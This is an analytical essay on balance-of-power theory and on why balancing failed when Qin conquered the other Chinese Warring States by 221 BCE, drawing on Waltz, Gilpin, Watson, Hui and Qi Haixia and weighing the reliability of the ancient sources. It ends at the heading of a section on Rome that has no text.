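# Historical state systems where balancing failed and one power absorbed the rest

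## State systems, balancing and universal empire

The balance of power is among the most influential ideas in the study of international relations. In the most common form of the theory, when one state grows strong enough to threaten all the others, they ally against it or build up their own strength. The strong state fails to subdue them, and several independent states remain. Scholars developed the theory mainly from the history of modern Europe, where no state conquered all the rest. Elsewhere, the kingdom of Qin had conquered every rival state in China by 221 BCE, and Assyria, Persia and Rome each came to dominate most of the states around them.

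Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave balance-of-power theory its best-known modern form, argued that balances form wherever states want to survive and no common ruler stands above them. States don't have to value the balance for its own sake, because a rival that grows without limit threatens their existence, and fear of that is enough. Waltz applied this to all times and places, writing that hegemony has led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), a collection of eight studies of premodern and non-European systems edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, quotes this line. It also cites Robert Gilpin, who wrote in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that in every known civilization the recurrent pattern was for one state to unify the system under its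 own rule.

Waltz and Gilpin were both realists, who thought that states seek power and security in a world without a government, but they reached opposite conclusions about where this leads. Gilpin had the agricultural world in mind and treated modern Europe as an exception, so the two could agree about Europe, but they cannot both be right about the preceding two or three thousand years.

### From independence to empire

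Hedley Bull and Adam Watson, of the English School of international relations, supplied the usual definition of a state system, a group of states in which each must take the behaviour of the others into account. Rome and Han China had contact through trade middlemen but did not form a state system, because neither planned its wars around the other. Kaufman and colleagues count as a member any body that acted on its own in dealings with others, especially if it controlled an army, which includes city-states and tribes.

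Polarity is the number of great powers in a system. A multipolar system has three or more, a bipolar system two, and a unipolar system one. Balance-of-power theory matters most in a multipolar system where one great power has begun to become stronger than the others, because the others then have a reason to try to stop it and still have the means.

Polarity records who is strong. How far the strong control the weak is a separate matter, and for that the most useful instrument is a scale that Watson (1992), in *The Evolution of International Society*, laid out between absolute independence and absolute empire. Neither extreme has ever existed, in his view. He divided the space between them into four bands that shade into one another like colours in a rainbow:

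- Under *independence*, states make their own decisions at home and abroad, within the limits that rivals and allies impose.
- Under *hegemony*, one power or a few powers can to some extent determine the external relations of the other states, while leaving them to govern themselves.
- Under *dominion*, the leading power also shapes their internal government, though they remain separate states. Watson's examples include the emperor Augustus and Herod's kingdom, and the Soviet Union and eastern Europe.
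- Under *empire*, the centre administers the other communities directly.

A universal empire extends the last of these to a whole system, with one state directly ruling all or nearly all of the states that used to compete in it. The word "nearly" is necessary because even Rome at its height had the Parthian empire to the east and German tribes to the north. Kaufman and colleagues therefore classify a system by whether one state dominates most of it.

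The step from hegemony to empire is a large one, because a hegemon's subordinates can change sides, while a province that wants to leave an empire must first find an army. In classical Greece, after the Persian wars of the early fifth century BCE, Athens and Sparta together led the Greek cities, an arrangement Watson calls a dual hegemony. Corinth followed Sparta into the long war against Athens that ended in 404 BCE. But Corinth still had its own government, revenue and soldiers, and in 395 BCE it used them to fight Sparta, with Athens as an ally.

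Multipolar and bipolar systems tend to lie toward the independent end of Watson's scale, but there are exceptions. Greece under Athens and Sparta was both bipolar and hegemonic. The five great powers that managed Europe after 1815 made up a multipolar system, but Watson counts their joint authority over the smaller states as a diffused hegemony. A unipolar system can fall almost anywhere on the scale, depending on how much of its strength the leading state has turned into control. Universal empire is the only condition that fixes both the number of great powers and the system's place on the scale, because no other great power is left.

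Watson also offered a metaphor that fits neither Waltz nor Gilpin. He suggested bending the scale into an arc and imagining a pendulum that hangs at rest somewhere between hegemony and dominion. Systems of independent states might then drift toward control by the strongest, and empires might drift back toward autonomy for their parts. He posed this as a question for the historical record. The metaphor is useful because balance and empire are not the only possible outcomes, and a good deal of history took place in the wide range between them.

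### Two brakes on expansion

In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), which compares ancient China with early modern Europe, Victoria Hui points out that realists usually give two reasons why a strong state would stop short of conquering all the others. Other states resist, and expansion takes more resources as it goes on.

Balancing is action meant to stop the strongest state from dominating the whole system. States balance externally by forming alliances and internally by building up their own army, economy or administration, often by copying whatever made the strongest state strong. A king who allies with the strongest state to crush a neighbour may think he is restoring a local balance, but he is not balancing in this sense because he is not trying to stop the strongest state from dominating the system.

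Suppose a system has five states, the strongest with 40 units of power and the other four with 15 each. The leader can beat any one of them, or any two together. If all four ally, they have 60 units against 40, and the leader either doesn't attack or loses. If they cannot agree on an alliance, each can try to raise its own strength, and if each reached 20 units, any two together would match the leader. In a passage that Hui quotes, Jack Levy, a political scientist who has written several reviews of this literature, says that the prospect of a blocking coalition deters ambitious states, and that an actual coalition defeats those that try anyway.

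The second brake on conquest works even if other states don't cooperate. The economist Kenneth Boulding gave the name "loss-of-strength gradient" to the rate at which a state's power declines with distance from its home base. A distant army needs a longer supply line, and after it wins, the conqueror has to garrison the new territory, administer it and hold down people who may not want to be ruled by it. In Gilpin's economic account, early conquests often cost little for what they bring, since a larger state can spread the cost of defence over more land and abolish the tolls its neighbours charged on trade. Later conquests cost more and yield less, until the next province costs as much as it is worth. A ruler who expands past that point weakens the state.

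The point at which a state stops expanding depends on roads, ships, horses, weapons and clerks. All of these change, so Gilpin could accept that expansion has a limit and still expect empires. A state that learns to move troops faster or tax distant provinces more efficiently can expand further. If the system is small enough, the state may be able to take over all of it before reaching its limit.

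### Why states that want to survive may not balance

Each state's wish to survive does not ensure that the group will succeed in resisting a conqueror, though Waltz's argument assumes it does. The independence of the system is a collective good, because if anyone stops the would-be conqueror, every state benefits, including those that did nothing. Economists have long known that people supply too little of such goods, because each would rather leave the effort to others.

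In the five-state example, the four allies have 60 units, but any three have 45, which still beats the fifth state's 40. Each ally can therefore reason correctly that the coalition would manage without it. A state that sits out avoids the losses of war and keeps its army intact for the next quarrel. Leaving others to do the balancing in this way is called buck-passing. The coalition is still strong enough if one state does it, but if two do, it has 30 units and loses, even though every state reasoned sensibly and wanted to survive.

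Bandwagoning, or joining the strongest state, does more damage. When one of the four joins the leader, its strength moves from one side to the other, and a 60 to 40 advantage over the leader becomes a 45 to 55 disadvantage. Some states bandwagon out of fear. A small neighbour of the leader may prefer mild subordination now to destruction later, which is hard to fault if the allies are far away. Others bandwagon for a share of the gains, the motive Randall Schweller describes in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994). States can also declare themselves neutral, appease the leader or simply submit, and Hui lists all of these among the strategies that help a conqueror.

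Hui's main objection to the standard theory is that it considers only the defenders' strategies. While other states decide whether to resist, an ambitious ruler can offer one state a slice of another's territory, promise a third that it is safe, and bribe ministers in a fourth. Each offer makes staying out of the coalition more attractive. The collective-action problem would exist without such offers, but they make it much worse.

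Balancing can also fail because rulers do not know which state to fear most. When several states want to dominate, the most dangerous one may be obvious only to later historians. A ruler worries about a neighbor's army and may well seek help against it from a stronger, more distant power. States can also unite against an old hegemon and, by breaking it, clear the way for a new one. The political scientist Stephen Walt proposed that states balance against the most threatening state, which need not be the most powerful. That may be a better description of how rulers behave, but it gives less reason to expect systems to stay balanced, since Kaufman and colleagues point out that states must resist the strongest state to prevent domination.

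Internal balancing avoids some of this, because a state that strengthens itself keeps most of the benefit. But a ruler who wants a larger army and more revenue usually has to take power or money from nobles, officials or cities, and they resist. Hui distinguishes two responses. *Self-strengthening reforms* raise armies and revenue through the state's own administration. *Self-weakening expedients* raise them through mercenaries, loans and the sale of offices, which get troops into the field sooner but leave the state with less control over its resources. She prefers the term "self-strengthening" to "internal balancing" partly because the same reforms that let a threatened state defend itself let an ambitious one attack.

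### When conquest pays for itself

How much these failures matter depends on what the strongest state gains from its first victories. The cumulativity of conquest, which is the degree to which conquered land and people add to the conqueror's power, varies a great deal. Conquest strengthens a victor who can tax a new province and recruit soldiers there, but it may weaken one who takes over a ruined countryside and a permanent rebellion.

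Suppose that in the five-state system, where the leader has 40 units and the others have 15 each, the leader conquers one state while the remaining three hesitate. If it gains all 15 units, it has 55 to the survivors' 45, and they are too late to stop it even if they ally immediately and without quarrelling. If it gains only 5, each side has 45 and a late coalition can still hold, although this overstates the coalition's strength, since three armies under three commanders seldom fight as well as one army of the same size. Slow and selfish states can therefore survive when cumulativity is low, but a single delay may be enough to defeat them when it is high.

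Cumulativity also weakens the second brake on expansion. If each conquest yields more than it costs, it is in effect an investment, as Hui puts it, and the return pays for the next campaign. This depends largely on administration, since a state with capable officials can extract resources from places that a cruder regime could only plunder. Gilpin thought land and power were closely linked in agricultural societies, because more fields meant more wealth, and more wealth meant more soldiers. Scholars still dispute whether conquest remains profitable in an industrial economy.

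### Two claims to test

Levy summarized the core of the theory as the claim that hegemonies do not form in systems of many states, because the threat of one leads the other leading states to balance. Kaufman and colleagues challenge this claim. The historical cases test separately whether hegemonies form and whether the leading states balance against the threat of one.

The first claim, about behaviour, is that a threat of domination usually provokes balancing. Testing it means examining whether states allied against the strongest power or copied its methods as the danger grew, and how many stood aside or joined it. Theorists also predict that neighbours of the rising power will balance more readily than distant states, because it will reach them first and because defending one's own territory takes fewer resources than sending an army abroad. They expect strong states to balance more readily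 than weak ones, whose contribution would make little difference.

The second claim, about outcomes, is that systems therefore usually stay balanced, with two or more great powers, and return to balance if they lose it. To test this, one counts the great powers over long periods and calculates how common each arrangement was.

Balancing is something states do, and balance is a condition of the system. States can balance hard and still lose, and a system can stay balanced with little balancing because distance or bad roads stopped the conqueror. A surviving balance is therefore weak evidence that states balance, and an empire does not prove that they don't. An empire does count against the claim that systems tend to stay balanced, and a long series of empires would count heavily.

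Some scholars now defend only the first claim, that states tend to resist domination. After reviewing four books on the subject, Daniel Nexon concluded in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), on the blog Duck of Minerva, that the stronger versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence. He thought a weak version was tenable, but only if it separated the mechanisms that Waltz described from the outcomes that Waltz predicted. This narrower position is defensible. But if states tend to resist domination and we still can't infer much about whether they escape it, the theory no longer gives a threatened state much reason for confidence.

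Other scholars keep both claims but limit where they apply. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), Levy and Thompson argue that the theory fits Europe and perhaps some other self-contained continental systems, but not the global maritime system. Leading sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers, and over the last five centuries states allied with them more often than against them. Their earlier paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), reports that even on land, Europe's great powers balanced systematically against powers that came close to hegemony, but not against weaker leading powers.

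That finding supports the theory in Europe, where coalitions that formed late still formed in time. It is more worrying for a system in which conquest is highly cumulative. There, a state that is only moderately ahead may need just one or two victories to become dominant, and the others may be too weak to stop it by the time it looks like a hegemon.

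## Qin and the Warring States, 656–221 BCE

For about three centuries, the states of ancient China checked one another much as Waltz would expect. Qin then conquered all the others in less than a century and a half. A good explanation of Qin's victory has to account for both the conquest and the long period of balancing before it.

The states began as domains that the Zhou kings granted to relatives and allies. In 771 BCE, an attack by tribal forces broke the court's military power. The kings kept their ritual standing for another five hundred years, but their vassals now acted independently. Hui dates the state system from 656 BCE, when Qi, an eastern state, gathered a northern alliance to protect the small state of Zheng from Chu, the great power of the south. The resulting war was the first to involve most of the major powers. Historians usually divide the centuries that followed into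 the Spring and Autumn period, before 453 BCE, and the Warring States period, after it.

### Three centuries of checks

Qi's alliance stopped Chu in 656. Internal power struggles soon weakened Qi, but Jin took its place and checked Chu again in 632. Camps led by Jin and Chu fought for most of the next century without either subduing the other, until they made peace in 546. Wu, on Chu's southeastern border, rose next and captured the Chu capital in 506, but Qin sent help and drove the invaders out. Wu had overreached, and its neighbour Yue conquered it in 473. In 453 three powerful clans divided Jin into the states of Han, Wei and Zhao.

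Seven major states remained. Qin lay in the west, Qi in the east, Chu in the south and Yan in the north, with Han, Wei and Zhao in the middle. (The state of Han is not the later Han dynasty.) Wei became the strongest and attacked Zhao in 354 and Han in 344. Qi intervened and defeated Wei both times. Qi then became the leading power, and in 284 an alliance of five states crushed it.

Balancing only partly explains this run. Jin fell to its own clans and Wu to overexpansion, which is a limit on conquest in Gilpin's theory rather than Waltz's. The great powers also did little to protect small states, absorbing nearly all of them while stopping one another from dominating the system. In *Balancing in Ancient China*, a study of why some coalitions in this system worked and others failed, the scholar Qi Haixia notes that there were hundreds of states in the Spring and Autumn period but only seven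 major and several medium-sized ones in the Warring States period.

The purpose of war changed over the same period. In Qi Haixia's account, a Spring and Autumn ruler who won a major war wanted other states to acknowledge his leadership, and he usually justified the war as a defence of the Zhou king. Chu, for example, once defeated the state of Chen and then restored it. By the Warring States period, rulers no longer sought the king's approval, and they fought for territory. Defeat had therefore become more damaging well before Qin became dangerous.

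Qin was an unlikely winner. For centuries it mostly defended itself, and it sometimes acted as a balancer, with both Jin and Chu seeking it as an ally. Between 419 and 385 BCE it lost a large, strategic area on the west bank of the Yellow River to Wei.

### What Qin changed

The reforms began in 356 under Lord Xiao, who had invited able men from other states into his service. One of them, Shang Yang, designed the programme. Qin borrowed most of it from earlier reformers, especially those of Wei, but applied their methods more completely than they had.

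Qin gave land to every registered man. A farmer with his own plot had a reason to produce more, and the government then took almost everything above what the household needed to live on. By one modern estimate, the burden was nearly two-thirds of a household's output, although Hui knew of no systematic study of the total. Peasants owed the state a land tax, a head tax, labour and military service.

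To collect grain and soldiers, Qin removed the nobility from government and appointed officials on merit. It organized its territory into prefectures, counties, townships and villages, which extended the court's authority to individual households. Previously, a lord stood between the ruler and the village and took some of its grain and young men for his own use. Once salaried officials replaced the lords, villages contributed more to the ruler's army without being any richer.

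Qin's army combined an elite professional force with universal conscription. Conscripts who gain nothing from a war have good reason to desert, so Qin rewarded success in battle with land, honours and servants, and punished evasion, desertion, surrender and defeat with penalties as severe as torture and death. Qin's annals record victories by the number of heads severed, with 40,000 in one campaign against Wei in the 270s and 150,000 at Huayang soon afterward, according to entries from the ancient histories that Riegel collects in *A Journal of My Misgivings*. The round numbers are hard to believe, but they show that Qin's officials thought enemy dead worth counting.

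The measures reinforced one another. New land supplied rewards for the soldiers who took it, and a conquered district could become another Qin county, with its own registers, taxes and conscripts. County officials increased the share of a conquered state's resources that Qin could use. That share mattered a great deal in the previous section's five-state example, where the leader could gain all 15 of a victim's units or only 5.

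This is why Hui considers self-strengthening reforms the most important part of what she calls the *logic of domination*, which also includes divide-and-conquer diplomacy and ruthless stratagems such as deceit, bribery and mass killing. She contrasts it with a *logic of balancing*, which consists of alliances against the expanding state and the rising costs of expansion. Neither logic is bound to prevail. An ambitious state can use diplomacy to break up the alliances and reform to lower the costs, and the outcome depends on how skillfully each side pursues its strategy.

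### The war record

Hui counted the wars in which at least one great power took part. From 656 to 357 there were 161, and Qin began 11 of them (7 percent). From 356 to 221 there were 95, and Qin began 51 (54 percent). Qin started a great-power war about once every 27 years before the reforms and more than once every three years after them.

Qin won 47 of the 51 wars it started and three of the five that others started against it. Other states responded jointly to its 51 offensives only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three defeated Qin, but not badly enough to halt its rise.

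The six rival states meanwhile fought each other in 27 of the 95 wars, more than three times as often as they combined against Qin. This is an undercount because Hui followed the convention of excluding wars between states that had both lost great-power status, as several had by the third century. Fighting among the six drained the manpower a coalition would have needed, and Qin often invaded a state whose army was busy elsewhere.

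Qin sat at the western edge of the system and had to march east to conquer its rivals, which should have limited its expansion. It overcame the distance by taking nearby territory and turning it into a supply base before going further. Because Qin expanded in small steps, no single conquest looked like an attempt to take over the whole system.

### Vertical alliances and horizontal diplomacy

In the 330s and 320s some statesmen began to argue that the weaker states should unite against Qin in what they called a *vertical* alliance (*hezong*). Qin responded with *horizontal* diplomacy (*lianheng*), making separate deals with individual states to prevent such an alliance or pull members out of one. The names fit the geography, since Qin's rivals stretched from north to south along its eastern side and a deal with Qin ran across that line.

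Alliances of all kinds, including vertical ones, were hard to keep together. Hu (2015), in *A Quantitative Study of Alliance Structures in the Warring States*, reconstructed the alignments of the seven states for each of the 233 years from 453 to 221 BCE. For at least part of 146 of those years, none of the seven was allied with another. The next most common pattern was a single bloc of three states, with the other four unallied.

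Wei shows how quickly alliances could change. By Hu's reconstruction, it had been allied with Qi and Han since 334. In 323 Qin reached an agreement with Qi and Chu, and Wei turned to a defensive league with Han, Yan and Zhao. The league did not deter Qin or Chu, and both attacked Wei. The next year Wei joined Qin. This alarmed Qi and Chu, who pressed Wei until it left in 319, and in 318 it marched against Qin as part of a five-state coalition. Wei had reasons for each of these moves, since it lay in the middle of the system with stronger neighbours on several sides. Its policy tended to depend on which of them was nearest and most hostile at the time.

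The coalition of 318 BCE was the first large vertical alliance, and it failed. Five states joined, but Chu and Yan sent no troops, according to Qi Haixia. Zhang Yi, the diplomat most closely associated with the horizontal policy, told Qin's king not to worry about such alliances because "even blood brothers fight over money".

In 312 BCE Qi and Chu were the two strongest states, and they were allied. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory to abandon Qi. Historians disagree about whether this meant 600 square *li* (roughly 144 square kilometres) or a region 600 *li* (nearly 300 kilometres) on each side. After Chu broke the alliance, Qin handed over only 6 *li*. The furious king of Chu launched two badly planned attacks on Qin. Qi did not help, and Chu lost both times and had to cede 600 *li* and two cities of its own.

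Chu was stronger than Qin until 312. Hui describes a similar reversal for Wei. In 341, just after Qi had defeated Wei, Qin's commander invited his Wei counterpart to peace talks, seized him, and took territory with hardly any fighting. In both cases one trick reversed the balance between two great powers. This was possible only because the victim had already quarrelled with its other neighbours.

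### The war on Qi

During these decades it was reasonable to fear Qi more than Qin. Qi had replaced Wei as the leading state in 341, and Qin did not match it until 288, when people spoke of the two rulers as the lords of east and west. Eastern states had fought both Qi and Qin. Qi, Han and Wei defeated Qin between 298 and 296, and in 287 they joined Zhao and Yan against it again.

Three years later Han, Zhao, Wei and Yan joined Qin in attacking Qi. Yan was the most determined because it wanted revenge for Qi's interference in its civil conflict. The others feared Qi's king, who had kept trying to enlarge his territory. They nearly destroyed Qi. It recovered its independence in 279 but not its strength, and it largely kept out of its neighbours' wars from then on.

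The war of 284 was a successful case of balancing by the usual standards, because the states identified Qi as a dangerous leader, combined against it, and broke its power. But they also removed the only state that could match Qin. Chu might have taken Qi's place, but Qin seized the western half of Chu in 279. Han and Wei had lost their best troops to Qin in 293, and Yan had never been especially strong.

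### Changping

Zhao was now the only rival with an army that could face Qin. It had created an independent cavalry in 307, but it used its new strength to conquer Zhongshan, a medium-sized state, and to expand along its northern frontier. When Qin was preparing to invade Chu, it asked Zhao for a peace agreement to avoid being attacked from behind. Zhao agreed, even though the fall of Qi five years earlier had made it obvious that Qin threatened every other state.

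Qin and Zhao finally fought over Shangdang, a Han territory that submitted to Zhao in 262 when Qin attacked it. Zhao's general Lian Po held Qin off for two years. According to Hui, Qin then bribed high officials at the Zhao court to have Lian Po dismissed. Qin crushed Zhao at Changping in 260.

Qin then besieged Handan, the Zhao capital, from 259 to 257. This time Chu and Wei sent armies and saved the city. Balancing had worked, but very late, because Qin now held about half of the territory in the system and, by Hui's reckoning, the other six states combined could no longer match it. They also did not act together. In 251 Yan attacked Zhao, hoping to take land from a neighbour that had barely survived.

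### The last successful alliance

Hui warns against concluding from the balance of strength that Qin was bound to win. In 247 BCE, Wei, Chu, Han, Yan and Zhao formed another alliance, defeated Qin and drove its army back to the Yellow River. These states were supposedly past saving, but they could still win once they accepted a single commander, the Wei prince Wuji. No other anti-Qin alliance had a unified command.

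Qin could not beat the general, so it paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that he wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him and the alliance dissolved. A last coalition of the same five states failed in 241. Hui thinks Qin's unification became more or less inevitable only after the dismissal, much later than one would guess from the maps.

Qin exploited a weakness inside the court that led the coalition, rather than a division between the allies. A large army, a talented commander and unified command made the coalition effective against Qin, but they also frightened that court, because a king who gave such an army to a talented relative put himself in danger.

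### Conquest, 236–221

Qin had expanded gradually until 236 BCE, when it switched to swift conquest on the advice of Li Si, a foreign-born minister. Li argued that the other states were already as obedient as Qin's own counties, but might recover and form another vertical alliance if Qin kept moving slowly. Qin spent heavily on bribes to prevent a last-minute coalition. Each of the six other states had to rely on its own people, and they called up men and women, adults and teenagers.

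Qin took Han in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. The order roughly follows a policy of befriending distant states while attacking near ones. By then, Han and Wei had each shrunk to the size of a single prefecture, and Chu and Zhao to about half their former size. Qi, the state furthest from Qin, had stayed neutral while Qin conquered the other five.

Conquered territory is often harder to keep than to win, but the defeated states' own reforms helped Qin keep it. They too had built coherent hierarchies of officials, though less centralized than Qin's, and Qin could take these over from the top and reorganize the territory into prefectures and counties. Hui points out that Machiavelli later made the same observation about centralized kingdoms. If the land had been divided among feudal lords, Qin would have had to make hundreds of them submit separately.

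### Why the others could not catch up

When alliances fail, threatened states can still balance internally by building up their own strength. Qin's rivals had already carried out reforms, some of which Qin had learned from. The rivals' trouble was timing, because by 284 BCE, when Qin had become the unmistakable threat, all of them except Zhao had suffered severe defeats.

Reform of this kind takes money and time, and it yields soldiers only from the land and people a state still has. Each defeat reduced both. Qin deliberately made recovery harder through a policy of attacking people as well as territory, killing defeated soldiers in large numbers. Replacing a generation of dead conscripts takes about twenty years, much longer than retaking a city can. Han and Wei became so demoralized that they gave up pieces of land without a fight, and every concession left them with fewer taxpayers for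 the next crisis.

Rulers became less able to reform as their desire to do so grew. Internal balancing has to start before the danger is obvious, when a ruler can least easily justify confronting his own nobles.

### Was it the reforms?

Other scholars do not accept that Qin's institutions explain the outcome. Qi Haixia argues that rival powers combined against the states of Wei and Qi but never did the same to Qin because Qin showed restraint. The rules of the time let a great power take cities from its rivals and absorb medium-sized states, but not annex another great power outright. Wei and Qi broke this rule and provoked determined coalitions. Qin asked only for pieces of territory until it was too strong to stop, so its neighbours misjudged its ambition and never balanced against it with full force.

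Qi Haixia's list of coalitions makes a rough check possible.

| Years BCE | Target | Coalition | Had the target violently annexed a large state? | Did the coalition succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | Wei | Qi, Chu, Qin, Zhao | Yes | Yes |
| 342 | Wei | Qi, Han, Zhao, Qin | Yes | Yes |
| 318 | Qin | Wei, Han, Zhao, Yan, Chu | No | No |
| 298–296 | Qin | Qi, Han, Wei | No | Yes |
| 294–286 | Qin | Han, Wei | No | No |
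| 287 | Qin | Qi, Han, Zhao, Wei, Yan | No | Yes |
| 284 | Qi | Qin, Han, Zhao, Wei, Yan | Yes | Yes |
| 274 | Qin | Qi, Wei | Yes | No |
| 259–257 | Qin | Chu, Wei, Zhao | Yes | Yes |
| 247 | Qin | Wei, Chu, Han, Yan, Zhao | No | Yes |
| 241 | Qin | Chu, Zhao, Wei, Han, Yan | No | No |

All three coalitions against Wei and Qi succeeded, compared with four of the eight against Qin. (Hui counts three victories in eight, so the two scholars disagree about at least one case.) That fits the argument about restraint. But coalitions against Qin succeeded half the time whether Qin had violently annexed a large state (one of two) or had not (three of six). These cases are too few to prove much, but they don't suggest that breaking the rule made coalitions effective. Counting the alliance of 247 as a success is also questionable, since Qin dissolved it with a rumour.

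Qi Haixia says that the six states failed to resist firmly because they did not realize how threatening Qin was. That may explain the years before 284 BCE, when the state of Qi was an equally plausible menace, but after that, exhaustion and mutual distrust explain more. Pines (2005), in *Biases and Their Sources*, a study of how the ancient histories portray Qin, finds that texts from after 300 BCE are full of denunciations of it as greedy, untrustworthy and cruel, "a state with a tiger's and wolf's heart". In one, Qin is described as the mortal enemy of the whole world. Educated people in the east therefore seem to have understood the threat, at least in general terms, decades before the final conquests.

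Still, Qi Haixia is right that reform was not enough without restraint abroad, a point that Hui's emphasis on institutions can hide. Wei is the best evidence. It led the way in reform, and Qin copied it, but Wei attacked two neighbours in quick succession, provoked the state of Qi to intervene both times, and never recovered. Restraint was not enough without reform either. Before 356, Qin had a cautious foreign policy but weak institutions, and it lost territory. Hui would partly agree, since she also thinks Qin was unlikely to have won without its diplomacy and tricks.

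Qi Haixia also thinks the system lacked a committed balancer such as Britain was against Napoleon. The state of Qi was the natural candidate because it was powerful, lay on the edge of the system and had led it before. It had balanced against Wei, but it no longer played that role after other states nearly destroyed it in 284, and those states were poorly placed to ask for its help.

The sociologist Dingxin Zhao, whom Qi Haixia quotes, also objects that early Spring and Autumn rulers used self-defeating methods too, so Hui's contrast between China and early modern Europe is less clear than it looks. This is a fair point about how the Chinese states began, but it does less to weaken her account of what they had become by the fourth century BCE.

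### Mountains and passes

The oldest structural explanation for Qin's success is geographical. Jia Yi, a statesman of the second century BCE, credited Qin's location, which was surrounded by mountains and had a high pass that invaders from the east had to attack from below. Sima Qian, a historian of the next generation, wrote that Qin did not necessarily win because of its mountain barriers, and that he could only suppose Heaven had helped.

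One weakness of geography as an explanation for Qin's success is that the same mountains did not make Qin a conqueror in the three centuries before 356 BCE. They also did not stop Wei from taking the west bank of the Yellow River. Other states had sheltered positions too, since Qi and Yan lay on the edges of the system and Chu had the whole south behind it. Qin's location was also a disadvantage in one respect, because it lengthened every march.

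Geography probably mattered more after the reforms than before. Coalitions defeated Qin several times without destroying it, and the victors of 247 pushed it back only as far as the Yellow River. Qi, by contrast, never recovered from losing one great war in 284. Qin's natural defences may have given it more chances to win by letting it recover from defeats. But they do not account for its ability to tax, conscript and govern, so geography can at most explain why Qin survived its failures.

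### How good is the evidence?

Hui's figures look more precise than their sources allow. Pines notes that only one narrative history survives for the two and a half centuries between the end of the *Zuozhuan*, the main chronicle of the Spring and Autumn period, and the founding of the Han dynasty. This is the *Shiji*, which Sima Qian (c. 145–90 BCE) wrote more than a century after the unification. He relied heavily on the official records of Qin, the only state whose Warring States archives seem to have reached him in good condition.

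These records are thin until the reigns of Xian (384–362) and Xiao (361–338), when they become detailed. Hui's dividing line of 356 falls in Xiao's reign. The *Zuozhuan* adds little on the earlier period, because its eastern authors mentioned Qin mainly when it dealt with Jin or Chu. Some of the jump from 11 wars to 51 could therefore reflect better record-keeping rather than a more aggressive Qin.

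Qin began a larger share of the recorded wars after its reforms, and gaps in the earlier sources are unlikely to explain much of the increase. Suppose the sources missed two out of every three wars that Qin began before 356, so that the true number was 33, but missed no one else's. The total would then be 183 and Qin's share 18 percent, still only a third of its later share. Because the earlier period was more than twice as long as the later one, Qin's yearly rate would still have more than tripled after the reforms.

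Excavated inscriptions show that early Qin was more important than the *Shiji* suggests, with rulers who claimed Heaven's mandate and received visits from the Zhou king. Pines suspects that someone at the court of Xian or Xiao trimmed the records to make the past look worse and the reforms more necessary, but acknowledges that this is speculation. If so, Qin rose from a higher starting point than the traditional story allows, though it was still weak in the fifth century. The *Mozi*, a philosophical text that discusses the military powers of that century, leaves Qin out.

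Uncertain dates and boundaries between campaigns also make wars hard to count. Riegel tabulates the corrections that the Qing scholar Liang Yusheng made to the *Shiji*'s chronology of Qin. The *Shiji* dates the capture of two towns to 266, for example, when Qin had taken one in 268 and the other in 266. Elsewhere it merges the attack on Shangdang with the Changping campaign, which changes the count. Most of the errors that bear on the great battles are only a year or two, however, and a Qin chronicle that archaeologists found in a tomb at Shuihudi confirms 260 as the year of Changping. For earlier periods, historians have also gained the *Xinian*, a history on bamboo strips that an anonymous donor gave to Qinghua University in 2008 (Milburn 2016, *The Xinian*).

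The 92 percent success rate deserves more suspicion, since victors have little reason to record failed raids. But Qin's records do include its defeats by coalitions, and nobody doubts that its rivals shrank.

The stories about Qin's stratagems are the least secure part of the case. For events outside Qin, the *Shiji* relies heavily on collections of anecdotes about clever advisers. Secret bribes at foreign courts are hard to verify, and a defeated general's admirers could use them to excuse his loss. The commanders dismissed before Changping and after 247 may well have lost their posts without any bribery by Qin. The evidence for the reforms is much firmer. Excavated statutes show Qin law in operation, and the ritual bronzes of the old aristocracy almost disappear from Qin graves from the fourth century onward. Hui's claim that Qin built an unusually strong administration would hold even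 if half the stories about its diplomacy were invented.

### Collapse and restoration

In 221 the king of Qin took the title of First Emperor. Some of his ministers wanted to make royal sons kings of distant regions. Li Si objected, in a speech translated in *The Ch'in Interlude*, that the Zhou had done this and their kinsmen had grown apart and attacked each other like enemies. He proposed administrative districts everywhere, and the emperor agreed. The conquered states went straight to the far end of Watson's scale, with no period as self-governing subordinates. In *Another Life of the First Emperor*, Pines lists the measures that followed, including the destruction of internal fortifications, new lines of communication, and a single set of laws, weights, measures, coins and written characters. An inscription of 219, quoted in the textbook chapter *The Qin Dynasty and the Transition from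 Ancient to Imperial China*, included the promise that "Warfare will not arise again!"

No other state was left to balance against the emperor, but Hui argues that expansion still created problems for him. Not content with the lands of the six states, he pushed outward on several frontiers at once, and to support this he imposed military service, forced labour, land tax and head tax on his subjects. Under the old system, a Qin peasant could at least hope that victory would bring him land. Now obedience could mean hard labour, starvation or death, so people had less reason to fear the penalty for revolt.

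The emperor died in 210, and rebellions soon spread across the empire. Jia Yi wrote that the first rebels carried hoe handles and clubs against the imperial army. Zhang Han, the general the court sent against them, joined the rebels, reportedly because he feared that a powerful minister no longer trusted him. Qin is said to have ruined its enemies by making their courts suspect their best commanders, and its own court apparently came to suspect Zhang Han without any foreign interference. The dynasty had fallen by 206, fifteen years after the unification.

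Chinese writers began arguing about the reasons for Qin's fall almost at once. Jia Yi believed that even an ordinary ruler with mediocre advisers could have kept Qin's original territory. Ban Gu, a historian of the first century CE, thought it absurd to demand this of an orphan who had inherited a collapsing state. Qi Haixia blames a government that had relied on strategy and neglected morality. The most detailed source for these events is the *Shiji*, which quotes Jia Yi's essay. Tong (2021), in *Framing the Qin collapse*, finds that the *Shiji*'s compilers edited their sources into one consistent story of the fall and added their own opinions to it. The crushing burdens on the population are plausible, but the surviving account is unlikely to be neutral, since the Han dynasty had replaced Qin and needed to justify doing so.

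The old state system did not return after the Qin dynasty fell. Liu Bang, who was of peasant origin, obtained Qin's surrender and founded the Han dynasty. His successors ruled from Qin's former heartland and kept many of its practices and institutions. In Hui's view, the bureaucracy and army that the First Emperor left behind made it much easier to reunify the empire, and later dynasties continued to reunify it.

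## Rome and the Hellenistic kingdoms, 230–30 BCE

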